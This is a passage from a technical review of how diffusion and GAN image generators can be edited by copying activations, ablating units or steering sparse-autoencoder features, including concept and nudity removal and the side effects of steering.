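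Other methods also copy keys and values, as MasaCtrl does, but often to preserve the layout. One possible reason this works is that values carry shapes as well as colours and textures, as the survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes. *FreeFlux* (2025) suggests another: in some transformer layers, a location's attention depends heavily on position, so copied content is likely to return to the same place. In layers where attention depends more on similarity of content, copied content can follow an object to a new place. *FreeFlux* copies keys and values in the most position-dependent layers when adding an object to a scene, but finds that copying by position alone fails for edits that depend on similar content.

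The best time to copy also depends on whether the layout should change. MasaCtrl skips the first steps so that it can. *AttnRouter* was trying to keep the source's structure, and almost all the benefit of copying keys and values came from the first seven steps. Copying in any later group of steps instead gave about the same scores as not copying.

The newest methods restrict copying to parts of the picture. *Diffusion Image Editing via Asynchronous Token Decoding* (2026) substitutes the source's keys and values at the tokens that should stay the same, and also forces those tokens back towards the source. The paper reports the best background preservation among the methods compared on PIEBench, which supplied the prompts for RIEBench. The method is less suitable for restyling a whole picture, since most or all tokens must then be free to change.

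*Inject Where It Matters* (Goncharova, Ivanova and Alanov, 2026) builds a mask without a segmentation model. It runs FLUX.1-dev on the same noisy source latent with the old prompt and the new one, and measures how much each token's activation differs. The 20% of tokens with the largest differences keep their new activations, and the source's activations replace the rest. The method recalculates this mask at each block and step, and copies the outputs of nine of the 57 blocks during the first five of 25 steps. A fixed 20% is a compromise, because changing an earring affects much less of the picture than changing the background.

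A learning algorithm chose the nine blocks. It tried different sets on 640 PIEBench examples and favoured those with a high value of

reward = weight × CLIP similarity to the new prompt − LPIPS from the source

On the other 60 examples, the learned set changed the source less than an 18-block set from the earlier method RF-Edit, but matched the new prompt slightly less well. It also had a lower LPIPS than any of 50 random nine-block sets. Yet 20 of those random sets earned a higher reward, which is the quantity the algorithm was supposed to maximise. That is a disappointing result for the search. (The researchers had also monitored 20 of the 60 examples during training, so the test was not completely independent.)

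When Goncharova and colleagues changed the balance between the two terms of the reward, the algorithm selected different blocks, and at the extremes the sets had no blocks in common. The best set depends on how much change the experimenter wants, so I would not read the nine blocks as the place where FLUX stores layout.

Goncharova and colleagues penalise a higher LPIPS because they want to preserve the source, while Tumanyan and colleagues count it as better because they want the source's appearance to change. A method can get an excellent preservation score by barely editing the picture, as the near-copies from some of *AttnRouter*'s layers show. Structure distance is a better test of layout when the edit is supposed to change every surface, but it still needs to be paired with a measure of whether the edit happened.

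### Whole activations compared with single features

Copying whole activations transfers far more information than injecting a feature. In the SDXL Turbo blocks discussed earlier, each block's update has 16 × 16 × 1,280 = 327,680 numbers. Injecting a feature evenly across the picture requires only one number, the feature's strength, because its direction is the same for every picture. Transferring a feature's coefficients from another generation requires 256 numbers, one for each of the 16 × 16 locations.

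The method of Goncharova and colleagues copies even more. On a grid of 32 × 32 tokens with 3,072 entries each, a block's output has about 3.1 million numbers. Copying 80% of them at nine blocks and five steps, with two runs of the network per step, transfers about 226 million numbers. Neighbouring locations and successive steps repeat much of the same content, so these counts exaggerate the difference. But specifying a particular street with its doors, windows and parked cars takes more than one direction and a strength.

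Copying an activation vector is not very selective, because it sets every feature at that location to the source's level and also copies the part an SAE can't reconstruct. The experimenter can choose the layer, the steps, the mask, and whether to copy weights or values, but can't copy the shape of a T-shirt without also copying whatever colour that layer contains. Adding a feature is meant to be more selective about the property, but it can't specify a detailed arrangement. The SAE transfers in RIEBench lie in between, since they copy only selected features but take their locations and levels from a source generation.

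Copying has no strength to tune, and its effect doesn't accumulate over steps as the effect of repeated injection can. The copied activations come from an ordinary run of the network, whereas a large injection can produce activations that don't normally occur in the network. But copying requires a source picture and an additional run of the network at each step, and it can only supply what that picture contains.

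An experimenter could combine the two operations by copying the self-attention weights and layer-4 features to hold the layout, then injecting a cartoon feature in the middle steps to change the style. This might rearrange the scene less than the early style edits by Tinaz and colleagues did. However, the copied activations could overwrite part of the cartoon feature where the two edits overlap, so the experimenter should inject it at a later layer than the copied ones.

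## What happens to the image when a feature is removed?

When an experimenter removes a feature, the rest of the network still produces a complete picture, so something else replaces what the feature contributed. Styles have proved fairly easy to remove, often by suppressing a single feature. Objects are less predictable and may vanish, shrink, or reappear elsewhere in the picture.

### Switching off units in a GAN

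The early evidence comes from GANs. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied generators that each draw one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. They had no SAEs, so they edited units. A unit is one channel of a layer, which is the same entry of the activation vector at every image location.

GAN Dissection labelled each unit by enlarging its activation map to the size of the picture, marking the locations above a threshold, and comparing the marked area with a segmentation model's outlines. The overlap was scored by intersection over union (IoU). One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, shape and viewpoint. In that layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units in one layer matched sofas.

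A match is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues also searched for units that controlled each object. They gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1 that determined how far to force it on or off. They adjusted the weights to maximise how much more of the object appeared with the units on than off, and kept the 20 units with the largest weights. They forced a unit off by setting it to zero (ablation) and on by setting it to its average value where the object is present (clamping).

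In the conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were ablated. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The kind of scene also mattered, since windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows only shrank or became fewer, and in others similar-looking objects, such as paintings, took their place.

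Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs, so the generator may never have learned to draw such a room without them. This is plausible, but redundancy could produce the same result. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units for every object, and if more units carry chairs than curtains, 20 is a smaller share of the chair units. Ablating progressively more chair units would help to separate the two explanations by showing whether the chairs disappear before the whole room becomes distorted.

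Ablation can also improve a picture. The researchers spent about ten minutes finding the 20 units that were most active on visible artefacts, then switched them off. Human raters judged the edited picture more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when the researchers switched off 20 random units instead. Ablating the random units left FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, almost unchanged.

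### Why a door needs a wall

The result of inserting an object depended even more on its surroundings. Bau and colleagues clamped 20 door units at one location in pictures of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork, and their size, orientation and material suited the building. The same edit in the sky or on a tree produced no door.

The researchers traced the effect of inserting a door through the network. The change they made at layer 4 grew as it passed through later layers, peaking at layer 12, but it grew much less near trees and sky than near buildings. Later layers therefore amplify or suppress an inserted object according to its context. They may respond to removals similarly, restoring a chair removed from a conference room because the rest of the room makes one likely, but the door experiment did not test this.

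### Removing a concept from a diffusion model

People usually remove concepts from diffusion models to stop the models from producing certain content, such as nudity or a living artist's style. Most earlier methods retrain the model's weights. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) changed SAE coefficients during generation without changing the weights.

Their main test used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. It comes with a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 that its creators fine-tuned to draw all of them. The method has five steps:

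1. Bypass each cross-attention block in turn and find the one whose loss does the most damage to styles or to objects. This led to up.1.2 for styles and up.1.1 for objects.
2. Train one SAE for each of these two blocks, on activations from all 50 denoising steps. Each SAE has 20,480 features, of which 32 are active at a typical location.
3. Score every feature for the target concept, separately at each step. The score is the feature's share of the total activation in pictures with the concept, minus its share in pictures without it.
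4. Discard features that are almost never active or active unusually often, then select those with the highest scores.
5. During generation, at every step, multiply the selected features' coefficients by a negative number wherever they exceed their usual average.

RIEBench's ranking, described earlier, adapts this score. The method uses the same SAE throughout but scores features separately for each step, so the features it suppresses can change during generation. It suppresses only one feature per step for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object.

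Like the direct edits described earlier, the method keeps the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct.

### Ablation or reversal?

Cywiński and Deja call this operation ablation, but their rule is

new coefficient = γ × (average coefficient in pictures with the concept) × old coefficient

where γ is always negative. Ablation would require γ = 0. Suppose the average is 2, the old coefficient is 3 and γ = −1. The new coefficient is −6, so the edit reverses the feature instead of removing it.

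The size of the reversal depends on the average. If the average were 0.1 instead of 2, the new coefficient would be −0.3, which is close to ablation. The average covers all image locations, including those where the feature is inactive, so it could be small for a feature that is active in only a small part of the picture. A published γ is therefore not enough to determine how far the edit pushed a feature below zero.

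For styles, γ = −1 worked well in all cases. For objects, the researchers tuned γ on a separate set of pictures and chose values from −1 for towers and waterfalls to −30 for cats and frogs. The large negative values suggest that zeroing the selected features would not have been enough for some objects, but confirming this would require a comparison with γ = 0.

The rule also leaves a feature unchanged wherever its coefficient is below average. This avoids unnecessary edits to pictures without the concept, but a faint trace of the concept can remain.

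### How much disappears, and how much survives

The benchmark's classifier identifies the style and the object in each picture. A removal succeeds if the classifier fails to find the target in a picture whose prompt asked for it. The table also includes two methods that retrain weights, SalUn and ESD, with scores that Cywiński and Deja took from the benchmark:

| Method and target | Target removed | Other concepts of the same type kept | Concepts of the other type kept |
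|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| SalUn, styles | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| ESD, styles | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| SAeUron, objects | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD, objects | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |

For styles, the SAE method removed nearly as much as ESD and did much less damage to other styles. It was less impressive for objects, where SalUn did better on all three measures. (The SAE method still had the best average over all six scores, which is the basis for the paper's claim that it is the best overall.)

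A ruined picture would also count as a successful removal, because the classifier would not detect the target in it. In the paper's examples, though, the target object is gone and no other object has replaced it. The researchers note that the classifier's predictions for such images are largely random. With 20 kinds of object, a random prediction would match the target about 5% of the time, so random predictions probably explain only a small part of the 21% of object removals that failed.

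Cywiński and Deja also removed 49 of the 50 styles at once. The classifier failed to find the removed styles in 99.3% of pictures, and it still recognised the remaining style in 96.7%. This is strong evidence that the style features are fairly separate, although the researchers tried only three choices for the remaining style.

In another test, they trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion v1.4 to suppress nudity. Across 4,703 prompts designed to elicit inappropriate pictures, an automatic detector found 18 exposed body parts, down from 743. Picture quality on ordinary prompts changed little. The method was also fairly robust to adversarial prompts, which attackers optimise to bring back removed content. Its score for object removal fell under attack, but the researchers attribute most of that fall to the classifier's random answers.

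### Suppression in diffusion transformers

Xu and colleagues report that single SAE features can suppress styles in diffusion transformers too, without changing the generator's weights or training the SAE further. They selected the features with a procedure specific to style suppression instead of the text queries they used for steering. Their result fits the finding that one feature per step is enough to suppress a style in Stable Diffusion v1.5.

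*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeDIG, a method that tries to suppress unsafe content in general, including violence, hate and self-harm. SafeDIG trains SAEs on the difference between a model's activations for a safe prompt and for a harmful counterpart. To extend protection to a new kind of content, it keeps the SAE's encoder fixed and retrains only the decoder, which requires few examples.

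SafeDIG also ranks the possible places to intervene before training any SAEs. The candidates are the text encoder, the blocks with separate weights for text and image tokens, and the later blocks that process both together. At the chosen place, it applies one of two operations:

Blend: new activation = (1 − β) × old activation + β × SAE reconstruction

Repel: new activation = old activation − γ × (harmful part of reconstruction − old activation)

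Repel is meant to suppress harmful features, but it works differently from ablation. If an activation is (3, 5), where the first number is the harmful part, and the SAE reconstructs that part perfectly as (3, 0), ablation would give (0, 5). With γ = 0.5, the printed formula for Repel gives (3, 7.5), which leaves the harmful part unchanged and increases the rest. Transformers usually rescale activations before using them, so Repel could still weaken the harmful part relative to the rest, but the harmful feature would remain active.

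The researchers generated ten pictures for each prompt and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. They also adapted the method of Cywiński and Deja to both transformers:

| Model | Method | Unsafe pictures | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | None | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SAeUron, adapted | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% |
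| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SAeUron, adapted | 39.6% | 84.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SafeDIG | 25.7% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG cut the share of unsafe pictures by 53% in FLUX and 44% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. But ten pictures generated from one of these prompts would still often include an unsafe one. The main results use whichever combination of place and operation ranked highest, so they don't isolate the effect of suppressing harmful features.

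With the adapted SAeUron, fewer pictures were unsafe, but more prompts produced them. In FLUX, prompts that produced any unsafe pictures averaged 4.6 in ten before the edit and 3.7 after it. For sexual content alone, the share of unsafe pictures fell only from 16.5% to 14.9%, whereas SafeDIG reduced it to 8.0%.

That falls far short of the near-elimination of nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The tests used different detectors, and Xue and colleagues were adapting a competitor's U-Net method to a different architecture, so its original developers might have achieved more. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a removal that works in a U-Net will also work in a transformer.

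### Deleted objects that move

RIEBench, the editing benchmark for SDXL Turbo, includes 43 examples of deleting an object. Surkov and colleagues first generated the picture with the object and outlined the object. They ranked features by how much more active each was inside the outline than outside. Then they generated the picture again, and inside the outline they subtracted the object's features and added the background's.

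As mentioned earlier, the object often just moved to a different part of the picture.

A removed object can reappear elsewhere in the image, probably because the mask limits the edit to the object's original position while the prompt still names the object. Cross-attention makes that word available at other locations, so the object can form there instead. If this explanation is right, better features would not solve the problem.

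Cywiński and Deja suppress the selected features wherever they are sufficiently active, without using a mask. This should prevent the object from reappearing elsewhere in the image, although neither study compared masked and unmasked removal. However, an unmasked edit can't delete one of two dogs and keep the other.

### Other ways removal fails

The SAE may split a concept among several features. Some of the features that Cywiński and Deja selected for dogs represent ears and others paws, so suppressing only a few could leave much of the dog in the image. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that this splitting is a weakness of SAEs trained without labels, and describes one trained with labelled concepts so that each concept gets a single feature. It reports that this reduced the search for suitable settings by about 97% compared with the leading SAE method.

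*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets a concept use many features, but trains the SAE to give different concepts clearly separate patterns of activity. Removal can then target a concept's whole pattern.

Redundancy may also explain why reversal can work where ablation fails. Suppose three features represent "cat", each with a coefficient of 3, and later layers respond to the total of 9. Ablating one leaves 6, and the image probably still shows a cat. Reversing it to −6 brings the total to 0. Real features don't add up this neatly, but strongly reversing one feature could compensate for others that were overlooked during selection.

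Sometimes the dictionary has no suitable feature. Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on only 25 of the 50 styles. It removed those styles 99.8% of the time, but the other 25 only 51% of the time. Trying to remove the unfamiliar styles also did more collateral damage, and the classifier recognised other styles only 67% of the time.

Information can also bypass the edited block, and Tinaz and colleagues suspected that it did so through the skip connections. An edit on the up path comes after some of those connections have rejoined the main path, so less information should bypass it than an edit at the bottleneck. The prompt re-enters at later cross-attention blocks, which could restore part of a concept that an earlier edit removed. None of these studies measured how much content returns by either route.

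The feature is less likely to leak through the unprompted pass, because ablating it only in the prompted pass can push its guided contribution below zero. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the prediction in the prompted pass and 1 in the unprompted pass, where a half-formed object is already visible in the latent. With a guidance scale of g = 7.5, the guided contribution is 1 + 7.5 × (3 − 1) = 16. Ablating the feature in both passes reduces this to 0, but ablating it only in the prompted pass gives 1 + 7.5 × (0 − 1) = −6.5.

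Cywiński and Deja edit both the prompted and unprompted passes, even though they trained their SAEs only on the prompted one. In SDXL, adding a feature in both passes hid its effect. This should be less of a problem for removal, because removal subtracts more in the pass where the feature is more active, and guidance amplifies the difference between the passes.

### Which steps a removal has to cover

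Cywiński and Deja suppress features at every step, so their results don't show whether a shorter edit would be enough. Some of their features were active mainly in the early steps and others in the middle and late steps, which suggests that an edit confined to one stage would miss some of the features that carry the concept.

Starting the ablation late is probably the worse mistake. When Yeung and colleagues replaced the prompt at step 39 of 50, most pictures barely changed. If changing the whole prompt has so little effect by then, ablating one of its features is unlikely to remove an object already in the latent.

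The same experiment suggests that stopping an ablation early is risky. If an edit removes a cat's features for only the first 19 steps, the remaining steps resemble a switch from a prompt without a cat to one with a cat. Switching prompts at step 19 still changed some pictures considerably, so the cat could reappear. By step 39 this risk should be small. For objects, the cautious choice is to ablate from the first step through at least step 40 of 50, though no experiment has tested this by ablating features over different intervals.

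Style removal can probably start later than object removal. Cywiński and Deja tried to identify a picture's style from its SAE coefficients during a 100-step generation. Accuracy began to rise at around step 30, later than it did for objects. This evidence is correlational, but it agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that style edits worked best in the middle steps.

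## What changes when a feature is set in the prompt or image embedding before denoising begins?

Every SAE edit described so far changes the denoising network, so the experimenter has to choose a block and a set of steps. The experimenter can also change a feature before denoising starts, in the embedding that conditions the network. An encoder produces this embedding, a vector or list of vectors, from the prompt or, in some generators, from an example picture. Editing the embedding takes little work, because the experimenter changes it once and the network uses the edited version at every step. However, the experimenter loses most of the control over when and where the edit acts.

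### One edit for the whole run

Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads or cuts every prompt to 77 tokens, and the resulting 77 vectors supply the keys and values for every cross-attention layer at every step. A style feature added to these vectors is therefore present from the first step, when the layout can still change. This is much like rewording the prompt, except that the experimenter can adjust the feature's strength.

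An edit to the embedding has no position in the image. Suppose the prompt is "a dog beside a wooden bench", and an edit changes the value for "bench" by 5 units. A location on the bench with a cross-attention weight of 0.8 for that word receives 4 units of the change, while a location on the dog with a weight of 0.1 receives 0.5. Cross-attention works as a soft mask, but the model determines its shape, so the experimenter can't confine the edit to the left half of the bench. If the embedding is a single vector for the whole picture, the experimenter can't target individual words either.

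Some control over timing is recoverable. An experimenter can switch to the edited embedding partway through, just as Yeung and colleagues switched prompts.

### Clamping features in CLIP image embeddings

The early work used image embeddings. Daujotas (2024, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*) trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, each a single vector of 1,280 numbers. The SAE had 163,840 features, but only about 58,000 (35%) were ever active, probably because it was undertrained. The features included golden retrievers, image borders and "there being two of something". To steer, Daujotas encoded a picture, changed some feature coefficients, and gave the edited embedding to Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that can generate images from CLIP image embeddings.

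The SAE explained 88% of the variance, but pictures made from its reconstructions looked worse. Daujotas therefore added the reconstruction error (the original embedding minus the reconstruction) back after each edit. This is equivalent to editing the original vector directly, which most of the later denoiser studies do.

To show what each feature did, Daujotas clamped it in the embedding of a standard template picture, at 7.5 times the maximum activation found in the embeddings. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen examples clearly displayed the intended property. This is good evidence that most of the features have a visible effect at an extreme setting, but it doesn't show how much else changed in the picture.

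Some features left the template almost unchanged even at that strength. These tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts. The automatic labels were unreliable: the reviewer rated only 63% of another 200 as good or great explanations. One commenter, who had combined some 15 to 20 features, reported that steering tended to push the model rapidly out of distribution (into embeddings unlike any it was trained on) and damage its abilities. But Daujotas reported stacking hundreds of edits while keeping the pictures coherent. Neither measured this, and the result could easily depend on the strengths they used.

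A second commenter suggested ablating a feature in the pictures where it was most active. That would have complemented the clamping test, which shows only what a feature can add.

In a follow-up case study, Daujotas trained another SAE on a more varied set of 5 million pictures. It had 81,920 features, about 26% of them dead, and explained 65% of the variance with around 60 features active per picture. Several active features often seemed to represent the same thing, such as cats, which made it hard to steer by changing one at a time. Daujotas argues that each captured a different nuance of the subject rather than duplicating the others. Sparser SAEs merged them into more generic features but reconstructed the embeddings less accurately.

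Daujotas's solution was to steer groups of features. A clustering algorithm grouped the active features by direction, giving more weight to those with larger coefficients. The method used as many groups as possible while keeping each group's total coefficient at or above a minimum. Lowering the features for a subject, such as an animal, shrank it until it disappeared, so editing a vector with no spatial grid can still change the layout. Daujotas reported no success rates, only examples picked because they looked interesting.

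### Clear features that don't steer

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger test of clamping in CLIP's image encoder. They set one feature at a time to 50 and passed the result to UnCLIP, which generates a picture from an input picture's embedding. They set all other features either to zero or to their values for a blank white image.

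The researchers report that ordinary SAE features often produced noisy pictures, but elsewhere in the paper they call such pictures rare, so the frequency is unclear. Some of the noise may come from zeroing every other feature, which leaves an embedding unlike that of any normal picture. The researchers also describe decoding the edited coefficients without adding back the reconstruction error, so they may have lost some of the information that Daujotas preserved.

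Their most useful result comes from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images in text. They scored each of 65,536 features on interpretability (how well it matched a human concept) and steering (how reliably clamping it made LLaVA name that concept). Only 19% scored above average on both, though the other 81% aren't necessarily useless. About 39% scored above average on interpretability and 44% on steering, so 17% would be above average on both if the two scores were unrelated. An interpretable feature was therefore only slightly more likely than any other to steer well. The test measured text output, but it is a good reason not to choose a steering feature by its label alone.

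Kulkarni and colleagues then removed the worst features and added new ones trained to match named concepts. This raised UnCLIP's steering scores by only about 2% on average, although they found the images made with the new features cleaner.

### Adding a phrase to the prompt embedding

Most generators take a text prompt, and several can share the same text encoder, so an SAE trained on that encoder can work with more than one of them. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, let the user choose a concept by typing a phrase. The SAE encodes the phrase, and the method adds the resulting features to the prompt's embedding:

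edited embedding = prompt embedding + λ × (sum of the phrase's features, each multiplied by its coefficient)

The equation adds all the features the phrase activates, although the researchers describe the method as isolating single-meaning concepts. They also turn off the SAE's TopK rule while steering, so more features can contribute than the 32 or 64 allowed during training.

A negative λ subtracts an amount set by the phrase, whether or not the prompt contains the concept, so this is a negative injection rather than an ablation. As written, the addition also works position by position, so the phrase's second token changes the prompt's second token, whatever word it is.

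The main experiments suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an SAE with 3,072 features on layer 10 of the 12-layer text encoder. On the I2P dataset of 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, the share of pictures with detected nudity fell from 17.8% to 2.59% at λ = −0.1 and 0.36% at λ = −0.5. On four sets of adversarial prompts, λ = −0.7 reduced the average from 87.05% to 4.28%. The paper's text reports a 20.01% improvement over SAFREE, an earlier method, but the averages in its table differ by 29 percentage points.

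Violence was much harder to suppress. Even with the best of the five encoder layers tested, 43.73% of pictures from an adversarial set still contained violence. At layers 4, 6 and 8, the figure was above 82%. Violence may be harder to capture in a phrase like "violence, blood", though the two experiments also used different prompts and detectors.

The edit added 0.14 seconds to a generation that took 3.02 seconds. For 50 safe pictures, 22 volunteers were almost evenly split between the originals and the versions steered away from nudity. This suggests the pictures remained attractive, but doesn't show that they stayed the same.

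For photographic styles, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a larger SAE with 49,152 features on about 4,000 prompts covering 40 styles. Varying λ between −1 and 1 moved a picture between minimalist and maximalist, or between zoomed in and zoomed out. In SDXL Turbo, the phrase "full shot" changed a close-up of a dog into a full-body view. They also used the method with FLUX.1, which has a different text encoder, T5. They don't report how often the method succeeds at changing style or framing.

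### Steering the negative embedding too

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered single features in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They amplified a feature's direction in the prompt embedding and moved the negative embedding, which is used in the other guidance pass, away from that direction. Surkov and colleagues had found that the equivalent edit worked best inside SDXL.

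To label features, they kept only those active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions, about 10% of the dictionary. They then generated four pictures with and without each feature and asked a vision-language model what had changed. The labels therefore describe each feature's effect on pictures rather than the words that activate it. This is a sensible choice, since interpretability predicted steering only weakly in the LLaVA test.

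They checked the labels with CLIP similarity on 100 pairs of prompts and attributes:

| Picture | Text | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus attribute | 0.228 |

Olson and colleagues emphasise the statistically significant rise from 0.216 to 0.228, but steering also lowered the match with the original prompt by 0.048, four times as much. The table also omits the unsteered picture's similarity to the prompt with the attribute, so the reader can't tell how much of the rise comes from steering and how much from adding a word to the text.

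Stable Diffusion 3.5 was much harder to steer, which the researchers attribute to its three text encoders. They trained one SAE on the combined output of all three, and many of the resulting features had no clear meaning. That choice of training data may be part of the problem.

### Editing one word at a time

*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) had more success with Stable Diffusion 3.5, using an SAE trained only on T5's output. It finds the features that distinguish prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", combines the results from many such pairs into one direction, and adds that direction to a single token. Editing only the word for one person aged that person without changing another in the same picture. This gives some control over where the edit applies, as long as the prompt has a separate word for each person.

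The method also restores some control over timing by changing the edit's strength at each step:

strength = min(e^(tω) − 1, τ)

Here ω sets the overall strength, τ is a cap, and t grows as generation proceeds (the reverse of the convention used so far). With ω = 2, t running from 0 to 1 and a cap too high to take effect, the strength is 0.22 a tenth of the way through, 1.7 halfway through and 6.4 at the end. The picture can therefore form most of its layout under a nearly unedited prompt. In the paper's example of making a woman look angry, her necklace and hair colour changed without the schedule but were preserved with it.

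Kamenetsky and colleagues say that a strength of zero recovers the original embedding, but their equation gives the SAE's reconstruction of the token, which may differ from the original embedding. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for removing a person's identity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method avoids this difference by decoding only the change in the coefficients and adding the result to the text encoder's activations.

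An SAE may not be necessary for this kind of edit. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) averaged the differences between contrasting prompts and added the resulting direction to tokens chosen by a language model. In FLUX.1-dev, this raised a vision-language model's rating of how well the picture matched the requested edit by 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the SAE method of Kamenetsky and colleagues. The SAE method stayed closer to the original pictures, largely because it often failed to change the style or the whole scene.

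The choice of tokens strongly affected both the success score and the perceptual distance from the original image. Steering every token raised the success score only from 0.38 to 0.44 but increased the distance from 0.20 to 0.34. Steering only the first token gave a success score of 0.15 and a distance of 0.06, so the image stayed close to the original mainly because the steering had little effect.

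### Compared with steering the denoiser

Editing features in the denoiser gives more precise control over layout. Tinaz and colleagues could usually move an object to a chosen quarter of the picture this way, whereas the embedding edits changed framing, size or the number of subjects. An embedding might contain a usable direction for "on the left", but none of these studies tried to use one to place an object.

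Embedding edits and denoiser edits can both change style. With an embedding edit, the user can often specify the style in words, but applying the edit from the first step risks changing the composition too, as it does in the denoiser. An embedding edit can make a named object rusty or wet, but the SDXL Turbo painting tool can apply a texture to a patch that no word in the prompt describes. Some embedding features may also be unable to change fine surface detail. For example, the compression-artefact features had no effect in Kandinsky.

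There are a few comparisons between the two levels, but they don't isolate the effect of where the edit is made. Kim and Ghadiyaram compared their method with SDID, which learns a direction at the denoiser's bottleneck from 1,000 pairs of pictures per concept. Both used Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Nudity, I2P | Nudity, adversarial average | FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
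| None | 17.8% | 87.05% | 16.71 |
| SDID, in the denoiser | 3.77% | 57.10% | 22.16 |
| Concept Steerers, in the text encoder | 0.36% | 4.28% | 18.67 |

The text-encoder method did far better than SDID, but SDID doesn't use an SAE, and the skip connections may have let content bypass its edit. SAeUron, which uses an SAE in the denoiser, left about as little nudity as the text-encoder method on the same prompts, but the two tests had different baselines. Without any edit, the SAeUron test had 743 exposed body parts, fewer than the roughly 837 pictures implied by the 17.8% in the text-encoder test, so the tests can't have used the same generation and detection settings.

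In FLUX, Kamenetsky and colleagues compared their text-embedding edits with FluxSpace, which edits activations inside the denoiser without an SAE. Participants in a user study preferred the text-embedding edits overall in 93% of comparisons, but for preserving the image in only 59%. The test used only pictures of people. In Ekin and Gandelsman's broader test, the two methods' success scores were much closer, at 0.18 and 0.15.

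None of these studies trained SAEs on both the text encoder and the denoiser of one model and then made the same edits with each. Olson and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary but didn't compare them. RIEBench's prompt pairs would suit such a test, with edit strengths adjusted to give the same LPIPS, and with layout, style and texture scored separately. The embedding edits should also start at several denoising steps, so that the effect of where an edit is made can be separated from the effect of when it is made.

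## Which other attributes change when a single feature is steered, and why?

Steering a single feature often changes other attributes too, usually ones related to the intended change. In face generators, adding glasses tends to make the person look older. In diffusion models, one feature covers both sea and sand, and another affects both the texture and colour of animal hair. The two causes with the best evidence are that features often represent more than their labels suggest and that later layers spread a local edit across the picture. Overlap between feature directions probably contributes, but there is little direct evidence of it in diffusion models. Very strong edits make side effects worse, but strength alone can't explain why sand appears with sea rather than with snow.

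### Glasses and age in GANs

The clearest early cases come from GANs that generate faces. InterFaceGAN, a method Shen, Gu and colleagues published in 2020, edits the latent code, the vector of random numbers that a GAN turns into a picture. The researchers used classifiers to label generated faces, for example as wearing glasses or not. They then fitted a flat boundary between the latent codes of the two groups and used the direction perpendicular to it as the glasses direction. Moving a face's latent code in this direction added glasses but also tended to make the person look older and more masculine.

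Adding glasses to a generated face can also change its apparent age and gender, probably because glasses are more common among older people and men in the training photographs. When researchers subtracted the part of the glasses direction that pointed along the age and gender directions, they could add glasses with much less change in either.

In *StyleSpace Analysis* (2021), Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman edited single channels of StyleGAN2, a later face generator. Some channels had narrow effects, such as adding lipstick or turning hair grey. To measure side effects, they introduced a measure called attribute dependency. They used classifiers to score each picture for many attributes before and after an edit, then divided each change by how much that score normally varies between pictures. Attribute dependency is the average of these changes across the attributes the edit was not meant to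 affect. They compared edits that changed the intended attribute by the same amount.

Suppose an edit turns hair grey and moves the scores for age, smiling and glasses by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 of their normal variation. The attribute dependency is the average of these changes, (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.3. Edits to single channels generally had lower attribute dependency than edits along InterFaceGAN's directions, so they changed other attributes less.

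The measure depends on the classifiers, which learn from photographs with the same correlations. An age classifier may treat grey hair as a sign of age, so greying the hair may raise its score even if the face hasn't changed.

### Cases in diffusion models

Some of the cases from diffusion models involve one feature and others involve several:

| Intended edit | Features edited | Related or unintended change | Study |
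|---|---|---|---|
| Beach look | One (524) | The feature is active when sea and sand appear together | Tinaz and colleagues |
| Colour | One (3936) | Blue when reversed, orange when strengthened | Surkov and colleagues |
| Shadow | One (500) | Light when reversed, shadow when strengthened | Surkov and colleagues |
| Illumination | One (2727) | Shadow when reversed, light when strengthened | Surkov and colleagues |
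| Animal hair texture | One (2314) | Hair became less grey or more brown | Surkov and colleagues |
| Red dress | One (5824) | The picture outside the dress changed | Xu and colleagues |
| Book in the top-left quarter | Several | A tea cup became a book | Tinaz and colleagues |
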